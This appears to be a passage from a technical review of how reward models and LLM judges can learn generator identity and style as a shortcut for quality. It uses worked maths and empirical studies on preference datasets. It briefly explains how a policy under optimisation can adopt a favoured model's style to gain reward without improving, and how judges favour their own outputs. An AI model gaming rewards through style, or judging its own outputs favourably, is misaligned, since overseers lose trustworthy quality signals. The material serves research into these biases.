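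Attribution is less reliable in pooled data than in fixed-pair data. UltraFeedback has 17 generators, each of which wrote about one response in 17. If a detector for one of them had 95% sensitivity and specificity, only about 54% of the responses it flagged would come from that generator. The pool also includes three sizes of Llama 2, which a classifier may confuse. Fixed-pair data can be difficult too if both generators belong to one family. For example, the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 can be hard to separate. Still, a reward model compares both responses to the same prompt, which makes weak differences easier to use.

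The preference labels may also be most predictable on the prompts where the generators are easiest to recognise. Ghosh and colleagues showed human raters five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, always from the same two models. The raters consistently picked the same model only 46% of the time. Both human raters and language models acting as raters were more consistent on prompts with high separability. A generator's identity can therefore be both easy to detect and useful for predicting the label on the same prompts. This doesn't show that raters reward a familiar style, since a clear difference in quality would have the same effect.

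Once the reward model is in use, it scores responses from the language model in training, which may not have written any of the preference data and changes with every update. Both conditions also make attribution harder. If the reward model has learned to favour one generator's habits, it will probably give higher scores to new text that resembles that generator's, much as a closed-set classifier attributes responses from a model outside its candidate set to the most similar candidate.

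## How generator identity can replace quality in a reward model

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict which response the annotator chose. It can learn to score responses by which model wrote them instead of how good they are if the generators are recognisable from the text, their identities help predict the annotator's choice, and recognising them is easier to learn than judging quality.

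Even classifiers that only count words can usually identify which model generated an unedited response. A reward model can learn to do this easily because cues such as headers and stock phrases look much the same whatever the prompt is about. Quality is harder to learn because it has no such fixed signs. For example, judging whether a proof is correct requires checking its steps.

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested generator identification and preference prediction on the same texts. These came from EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a short video and choose the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. A classifier based on word counts identified which of seven generators wrote a description 99.5% of the time. A fine-tuned language model with seven billion parameters predicted which description people preferred with an F1 of 0.665,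 where guessing gives about 0.5. Noisy labels probably explain some of this difference, because only one person judged each pair. But a reward model has to learn from labels like these, and the noise makes quality harder to detect.

### How the label comes to depend on the generator

In fixed-pair data such as those of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the label depends entirely on which model wrote the response, because a rule always prefers the larger model's. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, also used such pairs. The larger model usually writes the better answer, but on some prompts the smaller one does, and the rule still marks its answer as rejected.

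Even without a rule, the label depends on the generator because some models are better than others. For one of their experiments, Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by their average score on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and coding, which ranged from 25.6% for Qwen2-0.5B to 78.9% for Gemma 2 27B. A careful annotator comparing answers by those two would choose Gemma's most of the time and usually be right. In EmoPrefer, the seven generators won between 32% and 79% of their comparisons. Length alone doesn't explain this range, since the wordiest generator won only 63%.

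A language model that assigns the labels can add a bias towards text like its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the chance that a judge prefers its own response as

$$P(\text{judge prefers its own response}) = \sigma(\delta + b),$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two responses and $b$ is the judge's bias. If the responses are equally good and $b$ is 0.5, the judge picks its own 62% of the time. Anyone who then trains on these labels will find that the judge's own responses tend to win, although they are no better.

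A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a high win rate alone doesn't show self-preference. Chen and colleagues therefore took the win rate that a panel of three other strong models gave the same responses and subtracted it from the judge's. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so there was no sign of self-preference. The excess over the panel was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B parameters) and 2.1 for the 14B model.

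The figure for the smallest model is hard to interpret. A judge that couldn't tell good responses from bad would pick its own poor responses about half the time, and this measure would make it look strongly biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing a judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for equally inferior answers by other models. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference in its reproductions of earlier experiments remained after this correction, and about half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 19 points.

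Some newer judges favour their own responses, while others disfavour them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. Each model judged every pair in both orders. Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response both times in 74% of the pairs that included one, while in pairs written entirely by other models it picked a given response both times in 43%. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 19% and 42%.

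Judges can also favour text by related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behave more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship persisted after controlling for the models' accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour student models trained on data written by the judge or a closely related model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models, which can also serve as judges, slightly favour the output of the language model they started from.

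A judge may favour its own responses because it recognises them or just because of their style. Either way, they win more often in a preference dataset than their quality warrants. If the judge disfavours its own responses, they win less often than they should. Both biases make the generator's name useful for predicting the label. GPT-4 scored every response in UltraFeedback, including its own, so a bias in either direction would have affected how often its responses were chosen.

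### One feature in fixed-pair data

How much a single habit gives away depends only on how much more often one generator has it. Curci and colleagues prove this for fixed-pair data. They consider any yes/no feature that a reward model should ignore, such as the use of bullet points, and a rule that picks the response with the feature as the chosen one. If both responses have the feature or neither does, the rule tosses a coin. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses with the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. If the two responses are independent, only the chosen one has the feature in a share $p_c(1-p_r)$ of pairs, where the rule is right, and only the rejected one has it in a share $p_r(1-p_c)$, where the rule is wrong. The coin tosses are right half of the time, so the rule's accuracy differs from 50% by half the gap between these two shares:

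$$\text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{p_c(1-p_r) - p_r(1-p_c)}{2} = \frac{p_c - p_r}{2}.$$

If the rejected responses have the feature more often, the rule can pick the response without it, so the general result is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}.$$

Suppose the chosen response always comes from the larger model, which uses bullet points in 80% of its responses, and the rejected one from the smaller model, which uses them in 30%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and chooses at random when both or neither have them, is right in 75% of pairs without using the question or the content of the responses. It is right in the 56% of pairs where only the chosen response has bullet points and wrong in the 6% where only the rejected response does. It is also right in half of the remaining 38%, which adds 19 points.

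The two responses aren't independent, because both models use more bullet points when the user asks for a list. The result still holds, because any pair in which both responses have bullet points counts once towards both $p_c$ and $p_r$, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

A reward model can also combine features. Three independent features with the same shares of 80% and 30% would identify the chosen response about 90% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't weaken the cue, because the difference between the two models' habits stays the same however many prompts they answer. The extra data only lets the reward model estimate that difference more precisely.

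The overall shares can hide a much stronger cue. Imagine that the larger model uses headers in 70% of its coding answers and 10% of its mathematics answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model uses headers 40% of the time, and headers seem to predict nothing. Within each subject, however, the shares differ by 60 points, which gives an accuracy of 80%. Curci and colleagues state this as a version of their result for any group of prompts $D$:

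$$\text{accuracy on } D = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_{c,D} - p_{r,D}|}{2}.$$

A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can learn to reward headers in answers to coding questions and penalise them in answers to mathematics questions. Checking a dataset only for an overall difference in headers or length would miss this.

Cues can be very strong within a single subject. Curci and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems, using eleven formatting features such as bold text, numbered lists and LaTeX symbols. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked chosen answer gets a higher score than a randomly picked rejected one, was 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, compared with 50% by chance.

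### Pools of generators

In pooled data, the generator that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the differences partly cancel. Curci and colleagues replace the fixed difference in their formula with its average over all pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\Big|\,\text{average of } (p_{\text{chosen's generator}} - p_{\text{rejected's generator}})\Big|.$$

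An annotator might instead choose the winner of each pair from the same two generators, which use bullet points in 80% and 30% of their responses. Bullet points are 50 percentage points more common in the winning response when the first generator wins, and 50 points less common when it loses. If it wins half of the pairs, the average difference is zero and bullet points don't predict the winner. If it wins 70%, the average difference is 20 points and bullet points predict the winner with 60% accuracy, compared with 75% when it always wins.

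The cue disappears completely only if the annotator chooses by quality alone and the feature is unrelated to quality across the generators in the pool. The generators must also vary within each subject. If the same two coding models answered every coding prompt, and one always wrote the chosen answer, the fixed-pair formula would apply to those prompts no matter how large the rest of the pool was.

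Curci and colleagues leave a full analysis of cases where style and quality are correlated to future work. If stronger models write longer answers on average, for example, length predicts the label even if the annotator ignores it, and adding more models with the same tendency doesn't help. They regard this as a property of the existing models rather than a fault in how the pairs were sampled.

This open case is probably the usual one. The formula applies to any yes/no feature of the text, including whether an attribution classifier would label it as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 is recognisable and better on average than the rest of the pool, this feature is correlated with quality, even if no single habit, such as length or the use of bullet points, is. The second assumption can hold for all features at once only if the generators are impossible to recognise or equally good on average. Pooling weakens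 simple cues, but the generator's identity remains useful as long as some generators win more than others.

### Why the shortcut crowds out quality

A reward model could in principle learn the shortcut and still learn to judge quality. The Bradley–Terry loss makes this harder. Let the margin $m$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In the form that Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give for the loss, a single pair contributes

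$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = 1 - \sigma(m).$$

The quantity on the right multiplies every update to the network from the pair. It falls from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The loss depends only on the margin, not on what produced it. Once headers and stock phrases alone create a margin of 4, the reward model learns almost nothing more from the pair, even if the chosen response is also better reasoned and the network has not yet learned to detect that. DPO uses the same loss with a different score, so the same factor appears there.

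A small example shows why it matters which feature is easier to learn. Let the score of a response be $a g + b q$, where $g$ measures the generator cue, $q$ measures quality, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that start at zero. In every pair, the chosen response is ahead by 3 on $g$ and by 1 on $q$, because the network picks up the cue more strongly. The margin is $3a + b$, and each step of training changes the weights by

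$$\Delta a \propto 3\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \Delta b \propto 1-\sigma(m).$$

So $a$ is always three times $b$, and the margin is $9b + b = 10b$. When the margin reaches 4, the cue accounts for 3.6 of it and quality for 0.4. Both features predict every label correctly in this example, so the training data give no reason to prefer quality. If the reward model later scores a pair in which only the worse response has the cue, the margin is 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and the model gives the worse response a 96% chance of being preferred.

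Ye and colleagues similarly divide the features a network represents in a response into those that reflect what people want and spurious ones that merely occur alongside them. A reward model can keep its loss low by using the spurious features to widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses. Its accuracy then falls sharply on new data where those features no longer accompany the chosen response.

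In pooled data, pairs that contradict the cue limit the damage by keeping the cue's weight down. If the cue gives the wrong response an advantage of 4, the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is 0.982, so the pair has about 55 times as much influence as one in which the cue gives the right response the same advantage. If one generator wins 80% of its pairs against another and the reward model uses only identity, training settles at a margin of 1.39, because $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.8. The factor is then 0.2 for the pairs the stronger generator wins and 0.8 for the pairs it loses, so the reward model still has considerable room to learn why it lost.

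The fixed-pair rule always labels the smaller model's answer as rejected, even when it is the better one. No training example therefore reduces the cue's weight, and the margin can keep growing for as long as training continues.

### The identity-only baseline

How much a dataset allows a reward model to gain from identity is easy to calculate without training one. The identity-only baseline is the accuracy of a program that knows which two generators wrote a pair, never reads the responses, and always picks the generator that usually wins. If generators $i$ and $j$ account for a share $s_{ij}$ of the pairs, and $i$ wins a share $w_{ij}$ of those, the baseline is

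$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\max(w_{ij},\, 1-w_{ij}).$$

Suppose a dataset compares responses from three generators, with each pair of generators compared equally often. A beats C in 80% of their comparisons, A beats B in 70%, and B beats C in 65%. Always picking the generator that wins more often would be right 71.7% of the time. A reward model could match this by learning to recognise the three generators' styles and giving each a fixed score. Scores of 1.45 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three win rates to within about one percentage point. A reward model that reached 75% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore be only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that used generator identity alone.

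On fixed-pair data, a baseline that uses only the generators' names predicts the label with 100% accuracy. Using more generators doesn't necessarily lower this. Curci and colleagues built one dataset from nine models in three tiers and always took the chosen response from the higher tier. Middle-tier models wrote both chosen and rejected responses, depending on the model they were paired with, so simple cues such as bullet points should predict less. But the two names still determine the label, so the baseline remains at 100%. It falls only when the data includes upsets or ties between generators.

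The win rates behind the baseline should come from one part of the data and be tested on another. If the same data served both purposes, with only ten comparisons between two equally good generators, chance alone would make one look like the usual winner. The baseline would then appear to be about 62% instead of 50%.

The program also ignores the prompt, whereas a reward model uses it. The usual rankings of chat models from users' votes ignore the prompt too, because they use a Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model a single score. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) replaces this with scores that depend on the prompt, since different models are better at different things. If A beats B on 80% of coding prompts but only 20% of mathematics prompts, and the two are equally common, the identity-only baseline for this pair is 50%. A program that also used the subject of the prompt would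 be right 80% of the time. The identity-only baseline can therefore understate how much a reward model could gain by recognising generators.

Baselines that use only the generators' identities come close to or exceed the accuracy of trained models. On 1,625 EmoPrefer pairs, a logistic regression given only the generators' names reached an F1 of 0.655, compared with 0.665 for a fine-tuned language model given both descriptions and 0.668 for one also given the video and audio. When Yang, Ma and colleagues shuffled the names at random, the logistic regression's score fell to 0.473. On an earlier version of EmoPrefer with only two generators, the names alone gave 0.797.

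*IsoVRBench* (2026) reports a similar comparison for datasets in which people chose between two generated videos. The generators' names alone predicted 74.1% to 78.2% of the choices. On every dataset, they predicted more choices correctly than VideoReward, the reward model that scored highest on the paper's own benchmark.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in people's ratings of chat responses, using a different measure. Together, the model that wrote a response and the position in which the response appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding measures of length, relevance, coherence and other features of the text raised this to 25.6%. These measures are crude, and better ones might explain more. Still, someone who knew which model had written a response could predict a fair part of its rating without reading the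 response.

A trained model that scores about the same as the baseline may have used entirely different information. The baseline shows only that the trained model's accuracy is not evidence that it can judge quality.

When both responses in a pair come from the same generator, generator identity gives no cue to which is preferred, so the baseline for such pairs is 50%. In the example with two weights, the difference in $g$ would be zero and the whole margin would come from $q$. If a fifth of the pairs in the dataset with three generators were same-generator pairs, the overall baseline would fall from 71.7% to 67.3%.

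Two responses from the same model tend to be alike, so the annotator has fewer differences to judge by and the labels may be noisier. Pairing them also doesn't remove shortcuts unrelated to identity. If annotators like long answers, they will still tend to choose the longer response.

Another option, which Yang, Ma and colleagues recommend, is to keep different generators but balance the winners, so that any two generators have equally many wins against each other. This also gives a baseline of 50%, but it can discard much of the data. If A wins 80 of 100 pairs against B, a balanced set can keep only 40 pairs, made up of B's 20 wins and 20 of A's.

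### When identity is useful and when it does harm

A generator's identity can be evidence of quality. If one model has given better answers than another on thousands of prompts, its next answer is probably better too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise reports that stronger models acting as judges prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference agrees with objective checks of which answer was correct.

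For predicting labels, relying on identity can even be the best strategy. Suppose A's answer is better than B's on 80% of prompts, and a reward model that reads both answers can tell which is better 75% of the time, whichever model wrote it. When its reading favours B, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{A better})}{P(\text{B better})} = \frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

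Suppose model A writes the better answer in 80% of its pairs with model B, and the network can judge quality correctly in 75% of them. Even when the network's quality judgment favours B, A's answer is still more likely to be better, so the most accurate policy is to pick A every time. Training rewards accuracy, so it pushes the network towards ignoring its quality judgments. Sometimes picking B would be more accurate only if the network could judge more than 80% of pairs correctly.

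Relying on generator identity causes errors when an answer is unlike its generator's average. On the 20% of prompts where B did better, a network that always picks A is wrong every time, while one that judged the responses by their content would have been right on three quarters of them. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same two generators doesn't reveal these errors, because the gains on the other prompts outweigh them. The problem shows up when both responses come from the same generator, since identity doesn't help there and a network that ignores content can only guess. It would also show up with responses from a new model that writes like B but is better than A.

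Optimisation can also break the link between style and quality. In the preference data, a style is associated with quality because a good model happened to write that way. A language model in training can adopt the style without getting any better, and adding headers and a stock opening is easier than reasoning correctly.

In the example with two weights, the cue adds 3.6 to a response's score and the difference in quality adds 0.4. Developers usually train a language model, called the policy, to get high scores and penalise it for moving away from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

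Suppose $\beta$ is 1, 10% of the reference model's responses have the cue, 10% have the higher quality, and the two are independent. After training, about 80% of responses have the cue but only 14% have the higher quality. With a weaker penalty, nearly all responses would have the cue well before the share with the higher quality rose much.

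## Evidence that reward models respond to generator identity

A reward model that relies on generator identity should do badly when the better response came from the generator that is usually weaker, and worse than usual when both responses came from the same generator. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found both patterns in reward models trained on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models.

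### Pairs seen and unseen in training

In PRISM, a user's first message received up to four responses from different models, and the user rated each response from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then wrote two responses to every later message. The dataset therefore contains 57,900 response pairs, some from different models and some from the same model.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets of these pairs, starting each time from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. Every subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them, so a reward model couldn't learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to others it hadn't seen.

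For each pair, they then used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that the reward models gave to the user's actual choice. With $y^+$ as the chosen response and $y^-$ as the rejected one, the three measures are

$$\text{TM} = \underset{\text{trained on the pair}}{\text{average}} P(y^+ \succ y^-), \qquad \text{TG} = \underset{\text{not trained on it}}{\text{average}} P(y^+ \succ y^-), \qquad \text{CM} = \text{TM} - \text{TG}.$$

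TM stands for training memorization, TG for testing generalization and CM for counterfactual memorization. Suppose the 20 reward models trained on a pair give the user's choice an average probability of 95% (TM), while the other five give it 40% (TG). CM is the difference, 0.55, so the reward models predict this choice mainly because they have seen it. If the averages were 95% and 93%, the models could predict the choice from what they learned from other pairs. Averages of 30% and 28% would give the same small CM even though the models predict the choice poorly, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed all three measures.

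They made three passes through the training data to make memorization visible, even though accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at 65% after one pass and fell to 63% by the end. Reward models trained in the usual way probably memorize less.

### Crediting the features

To find out which properties of a pair go with high or low values of TM, TG and CM, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each value from a description of the pair. The description included the differences between the two responses in 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and whether the response refused the request. It also included the gap between the user's two ratings, information about the user, and the names of the generators. The reward models themselves never received the names and could only infer them from the text.

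To divide the credit for a prediction among the features, they used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the network's expected prediction when it knows only the features in $S$. The credit for feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change in the prediction when $j$ joins the known features, over every order in which they could become known. Say the average prediction is 0.60. Knowing the generators alone raises it to 0.70, knowing the lengths alone raises it to 0.65, and knowing both raises it to 0.80. The generators add 0.10 if they come first and 0.15 if they come second, so their credit is 0.125. Length gets 0.075, and the two credits add up to the full increase of 0.20.

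The table shows the average size of the credit for the most important feature groups in PRISM. Only comparisons between the groups are meaningful.

| Group of features | Pairs seen in training (TM) | Unseen pairs (TG) | Difference (CM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
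| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Generator identity comes first in all three columns, and Verhoeven and colleagues call it the strongest determinant in PRISM. The order changed when they tested how much of the variation each group of features explained alone. Generator identity explained 27% for TM, 12% for TG and only 2% for CM, while the rating gap explained 36%, 30% and 21%. Generator names therefore change the network's predictions a lot when it has all the features, but by themselves they are weak predictors of which pairs the reward models memorized. One possible reason is that the effect of a name depends on other features of the pair.

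### What the reward models did with identity

The reward models ranked the 21 generators much as the users did. Verhoeven and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, and found values between 0.81 and 0.85. The reward models and the users therefore agreed on which generator was better in roughly 190 of the 210 possible pairs.

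When a usually better generator lost, reward models that had trained on the pair did moderately worse than usual. Those that hadn't seen the pair did much worse, especially when the winner was one of the least preferred generators. The reward models thus seem to have applied a generator's overall record to new pairs and memorized the exceptions in their training data. They also did worse when both responses came from the same generator, most clearly on pairs they had trained on.

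This is consistent with reward models using generator identity as a shortcut, but a reward model that judged quality well would also rank better generators higher. The analysis did not include a measure of factual accuracy. If the reward models had learned to detect factual errors, the analysis might have attributed the effect of those errors on scores to the generators' names, because some generators make more errors than others.

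The rankings offer weak evidence for the shortcut. Ranking generators by the average reward for their winning responses gave a similar order to ranking them by the average reward for their losing responses, with a tau of 0.80. The same comparison using users' ratings gave a tau of 0.69. The reward models' two rankings agreed more closely, as they would if each generator received a fixed bonus, but averages of users' ratings are also noisier, which lowers tau.

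Another weakness of the result for same-generator pairs is that any judge would find these pairs harder. In PRISM, they all come from later turns of a conversation, so they have a longer history, and two responses from one model tend to be alike. The analysis accounts for the gap between the user's ratings, but that may not capture the whole difference in difficulty. Verhoeven and colleagues say their results are associations and don't establish what causes the reward models' behaviour.

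They repeated the experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and fewer subsets. The values for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and generator identity was again among the most important groups, along with the rating gap, length and refusals. The finding is therefore less likely to be an accident of one small model, but it may not hold for reward models with ten billion parameters or more.

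In a second dataset, Community Alignment, one Llama model wrote all the responses. Apart from how strongly people preferred one response, information about the users mattered most for memorization, mostly because predictions were worse for unseen users with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. Even with a single generator, a reward model can therefore learn other traces of how people built the dataset.

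### When the usually weaker generator wins

EmoPrefer, the dataset of emotion descriptions, allows a more direct test of upsets, the pairs where the annotator preferred the description from the generator with the lower win rate. Yang and colleagues, whose word-counting classifier recognised the seven generators 99.5% of the time, also examined these upsets, which made up 552 of the 1,625 pairs.

Their score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for "the first description is better" and the F1 for "the second is better" in proportion to how often each is the right answer. After they removed 471 ties, one position was right in 1,000 pairs and the other in 625. A program that always chose the more frequent position would be right 61.5% of the time but score only about 47 out of 100, because its F1 for the other answer would be zero. Using only the generators' names gave a score of 65.5, more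 than 18 points above that baseline score, while using only length gave 56.1.

The design is sound in two respects. Yang and colleagues calculated the generators' win rates from the training data, so the labels of the test pairs didn't influence them. They also gave the trained judges an advantage by choosing the version of each judge that did best on the test pairs, and the names still matched the judges' scores.

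The table shows how the scores change on upsets. The judges read both descriptions together and predict which one the annotator preferred. The reward models score each description separately and use the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin of error is about 2.5 points for all pairs and 4 points for upsets.

| What makes the prediction | All pairs | Upsets |
|---|---|---|
| Generators' names only | 65.5 | 6.5 |
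| Length only | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text with video and audio | 66.8 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned judge that reasons before answering, text with video | 59.7 | 41.5 |
| Judge without fine-tuning, text with video and audio | 64.3 | 36.5 |
| Reward model, text only | 61.3 | 26.6 |
| Reward model, text with video and audio | 58.2 | 32.7 |

The fine-tuned judges score between 20 and 42 on upsets, well below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues report that these judges chose the description from the generator with the better record in 63% to 80% of upsets, and that the judge that reasons before answering did so in 59%.

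A low score on upsets doesn't prove that a judge uses identity, because selecting upsets also selects annotators' mistakes. Suppose one generator's description is truly better in 90% of pairs, and annotators pick the wrong description 30% of the time. The labels then favour the better generator in 66% of pairs, as they do in EmoPrefer. The other 34% are upsets, of which 7 percentage points are correct labels and 27 are mistakes. A perfect judge of quality would therefore agree with the label on only 21% of upsets.

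An error rate of 30% is high but possible, because only one person labelled each pair. Labelling mistakes can't fully explain the text-only judge's results, though. It did as well across all pairs as the judge that saw and heard the video, even though it couldn't check which description was accurate. It must have relied on how the descriptions were written, which could include their clarity or level of detail as well as the habits of particular generators.

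Before fine-tuning on EmoPrefer's labels, the judge model, Qwen2.5-Omni, already scored 64.3 on all pairs and 36.5 on upsets. Fine-tuning raised the first score to about 67 and lowered the second to between 27 and 31, depending on how much of the video the model received. Much of the pattern was therefore present before the judge could have learned the generators' records from the labels. The model's preferences may simply have overlapped with the annotators' taste in writing, and fine-tuning may then have strengthened that overlap.

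Yang and colleagues also tested a logistic regression that used both the generators' names and the lengths. Swapping the names at test time reversed 45% of its predictions, compared with 32% for swapping the lengths. The regression therefore depends on the names, but this doesn't show that the trained judges respond to generator identity, because they received only the descriptions and the media. A similar test of the judges would require rewriting each description in another generator's style without changing its content.

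### Removing the shortcut and the cost of doing so

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the content of a description from its length and its generator's record. They adapted ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality, and built a reward model whose score is the sum of three parts:

$$r(d) = r_C(d) + r_L(d) + r_G(d).$$

The part $r_L$ is for length, $r_G$ is for the generator's record, and $r_C$ is for everything else. Besides the usual Bradley–Terry loss, training adds the penalty

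$$\Big(|\text{corr}(r_C,\text{length})| - \text{corr}(r_L,\text{length})\Big) + \Big(|\text{corr}(r_C,\text{win rate})| - \text{corr}(r_G,\text{win rate})\Big),$$

where corr is the correlation within a batch of examples, and the win rate is that of the description's generator. The penalty is lowest when $r_C$ has no correlation with length or win rate and the other two parts correlate with them as strongly as possible. A further penalty keeps the three parts from using the same information. After training, Yang and colleagues discarded $r_L$ and $r_G$ and compared descriptions by $r_C$ alone.

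The correction succeeded in lowering the correlations. In the text-only version, both fell below 0.1, and the reward model picked the generator with the better record in 48% of upsets, about as often as chance. But its score on all pairs fell from 61.3 to 50.5, which left it almost useless. In the version with video and audio, the score on all pairs fell from 58.2 to 46.2. The score on upsets rose to 58.4, but only because the model tended to pick the generator with the worse record.

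The reward model may have learned nothing except length and the generators' win rates. But the correction may also have removed real information about quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If some generators describe emotions more accurately than others, a perfect judge's scores must correlate with the generators' win rates, so a penalty that pushes this correlation to zero would penalise the perfect judge too. The experiment shows that the correction worsens the reward model's performance by removing everything linked to a generator's win rate, but it can't show how much of what it removed was a shortcut.

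### Rewards and the style of particular models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five finished reward models that anyone can download, including some of the highest-scoring ones available. They asked whether a reward model gives higher or lower scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. Their measure starts from the average log-probability that a language model $m$ gives to a response $y$ to prompt $x$, per byte of text:

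$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even though they split text into tokens differently. But a plain, predictable sentence gets a high value from every model, so the value on its own says little about the style of model $m$. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract the median value from a panel of other models:

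$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s_p \text{ over the other models } p.$$

Suppose Qwen3-8B gives a response an average log-probability of −0.60 per byte, while the median for the other models is −0.65. Over 100 bytes, that difference of 0.05 per byte makes the text about 148 times as probable under Qwen3-8B as under a typical model on the panel.

Fein and colleagues calculated $\Delta s_m$ with ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses by 24 generators. Each of the 2,400 prompts, which came from real users, had two responses. For every combination of reward model and language model, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward.

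The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 for each of the five reward models, ignoring the sign. The square of a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in one ranking goes with the other, so 0.1 corresponds to about 1%. For individual language models, correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, or 4% to 16% of the variation, and some were positive while others were negative. The newest reward models were no better in this respect than an older, much less accurate one.

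Statistical significance means little here, because with 4,800 responses even a correlation of 0.03 is significant. It is more reassuring that the correlations remained when Fein and colleagues used a different correlation coefficient, replaced the median with the mean, or changed the models on the panel.

The measure can overstate how much a reward model relies on style. If text typical of one of the Qwen models is better, an ideal reward model would also show a positive correlation. Fein and colleagues did not hold quality constant in this test. Language or subject could have a similar effect. For example, a model that is good at Chinese will assign Chinese text a higher probability than the rest of the panel does, and the reward model may score Chinese answers differently for unrelated reasons.

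The method may also miss some reliance on generator identity for other reasons. It needs the exact probabilities that a model gives to each token, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide, so Fein and colleagues couldn't test for a preference for the style of ChatGPT or Claude, although both are common in preference data. How predictable a text is to a language model is also an indirect measure of who wrote it. A trained classifier might recognise a generator by a few phrases that hardly change the average log-probability.

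The correlation also pools responses to different prompts. A reward model may give high scores to all answers to an easy question and low scores to all answers to a difficult one. This variation weakens the correlation but doesn't affect which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. Comparing differences within each prompt would remove this variation. Pooling can also hide a preference that reverses from one subject to another.

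Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's length bias by finding a single direction in its internal representations that separates long answers from short ones, and removing it. They argue that no such simple correction can work for model style, because style is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt.

### A reward model that overrates one generator

Verhoeven and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reward models overrate particular generators. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, compared five reward models with people's votes in Chatbot Arena. The website gives each language model an Elo score, from which one can calculate how often people should prefer model $O$ to a reference model $R$:

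$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compared this figure with $\hat P(O)$, the average win probability that the reward model's scores imply when both models answer the same prompts. They measured the disagreement as

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{|\hat P(O) - P(O)|}{\max\big(P(O),\, 1-P(O)\big)}.$$

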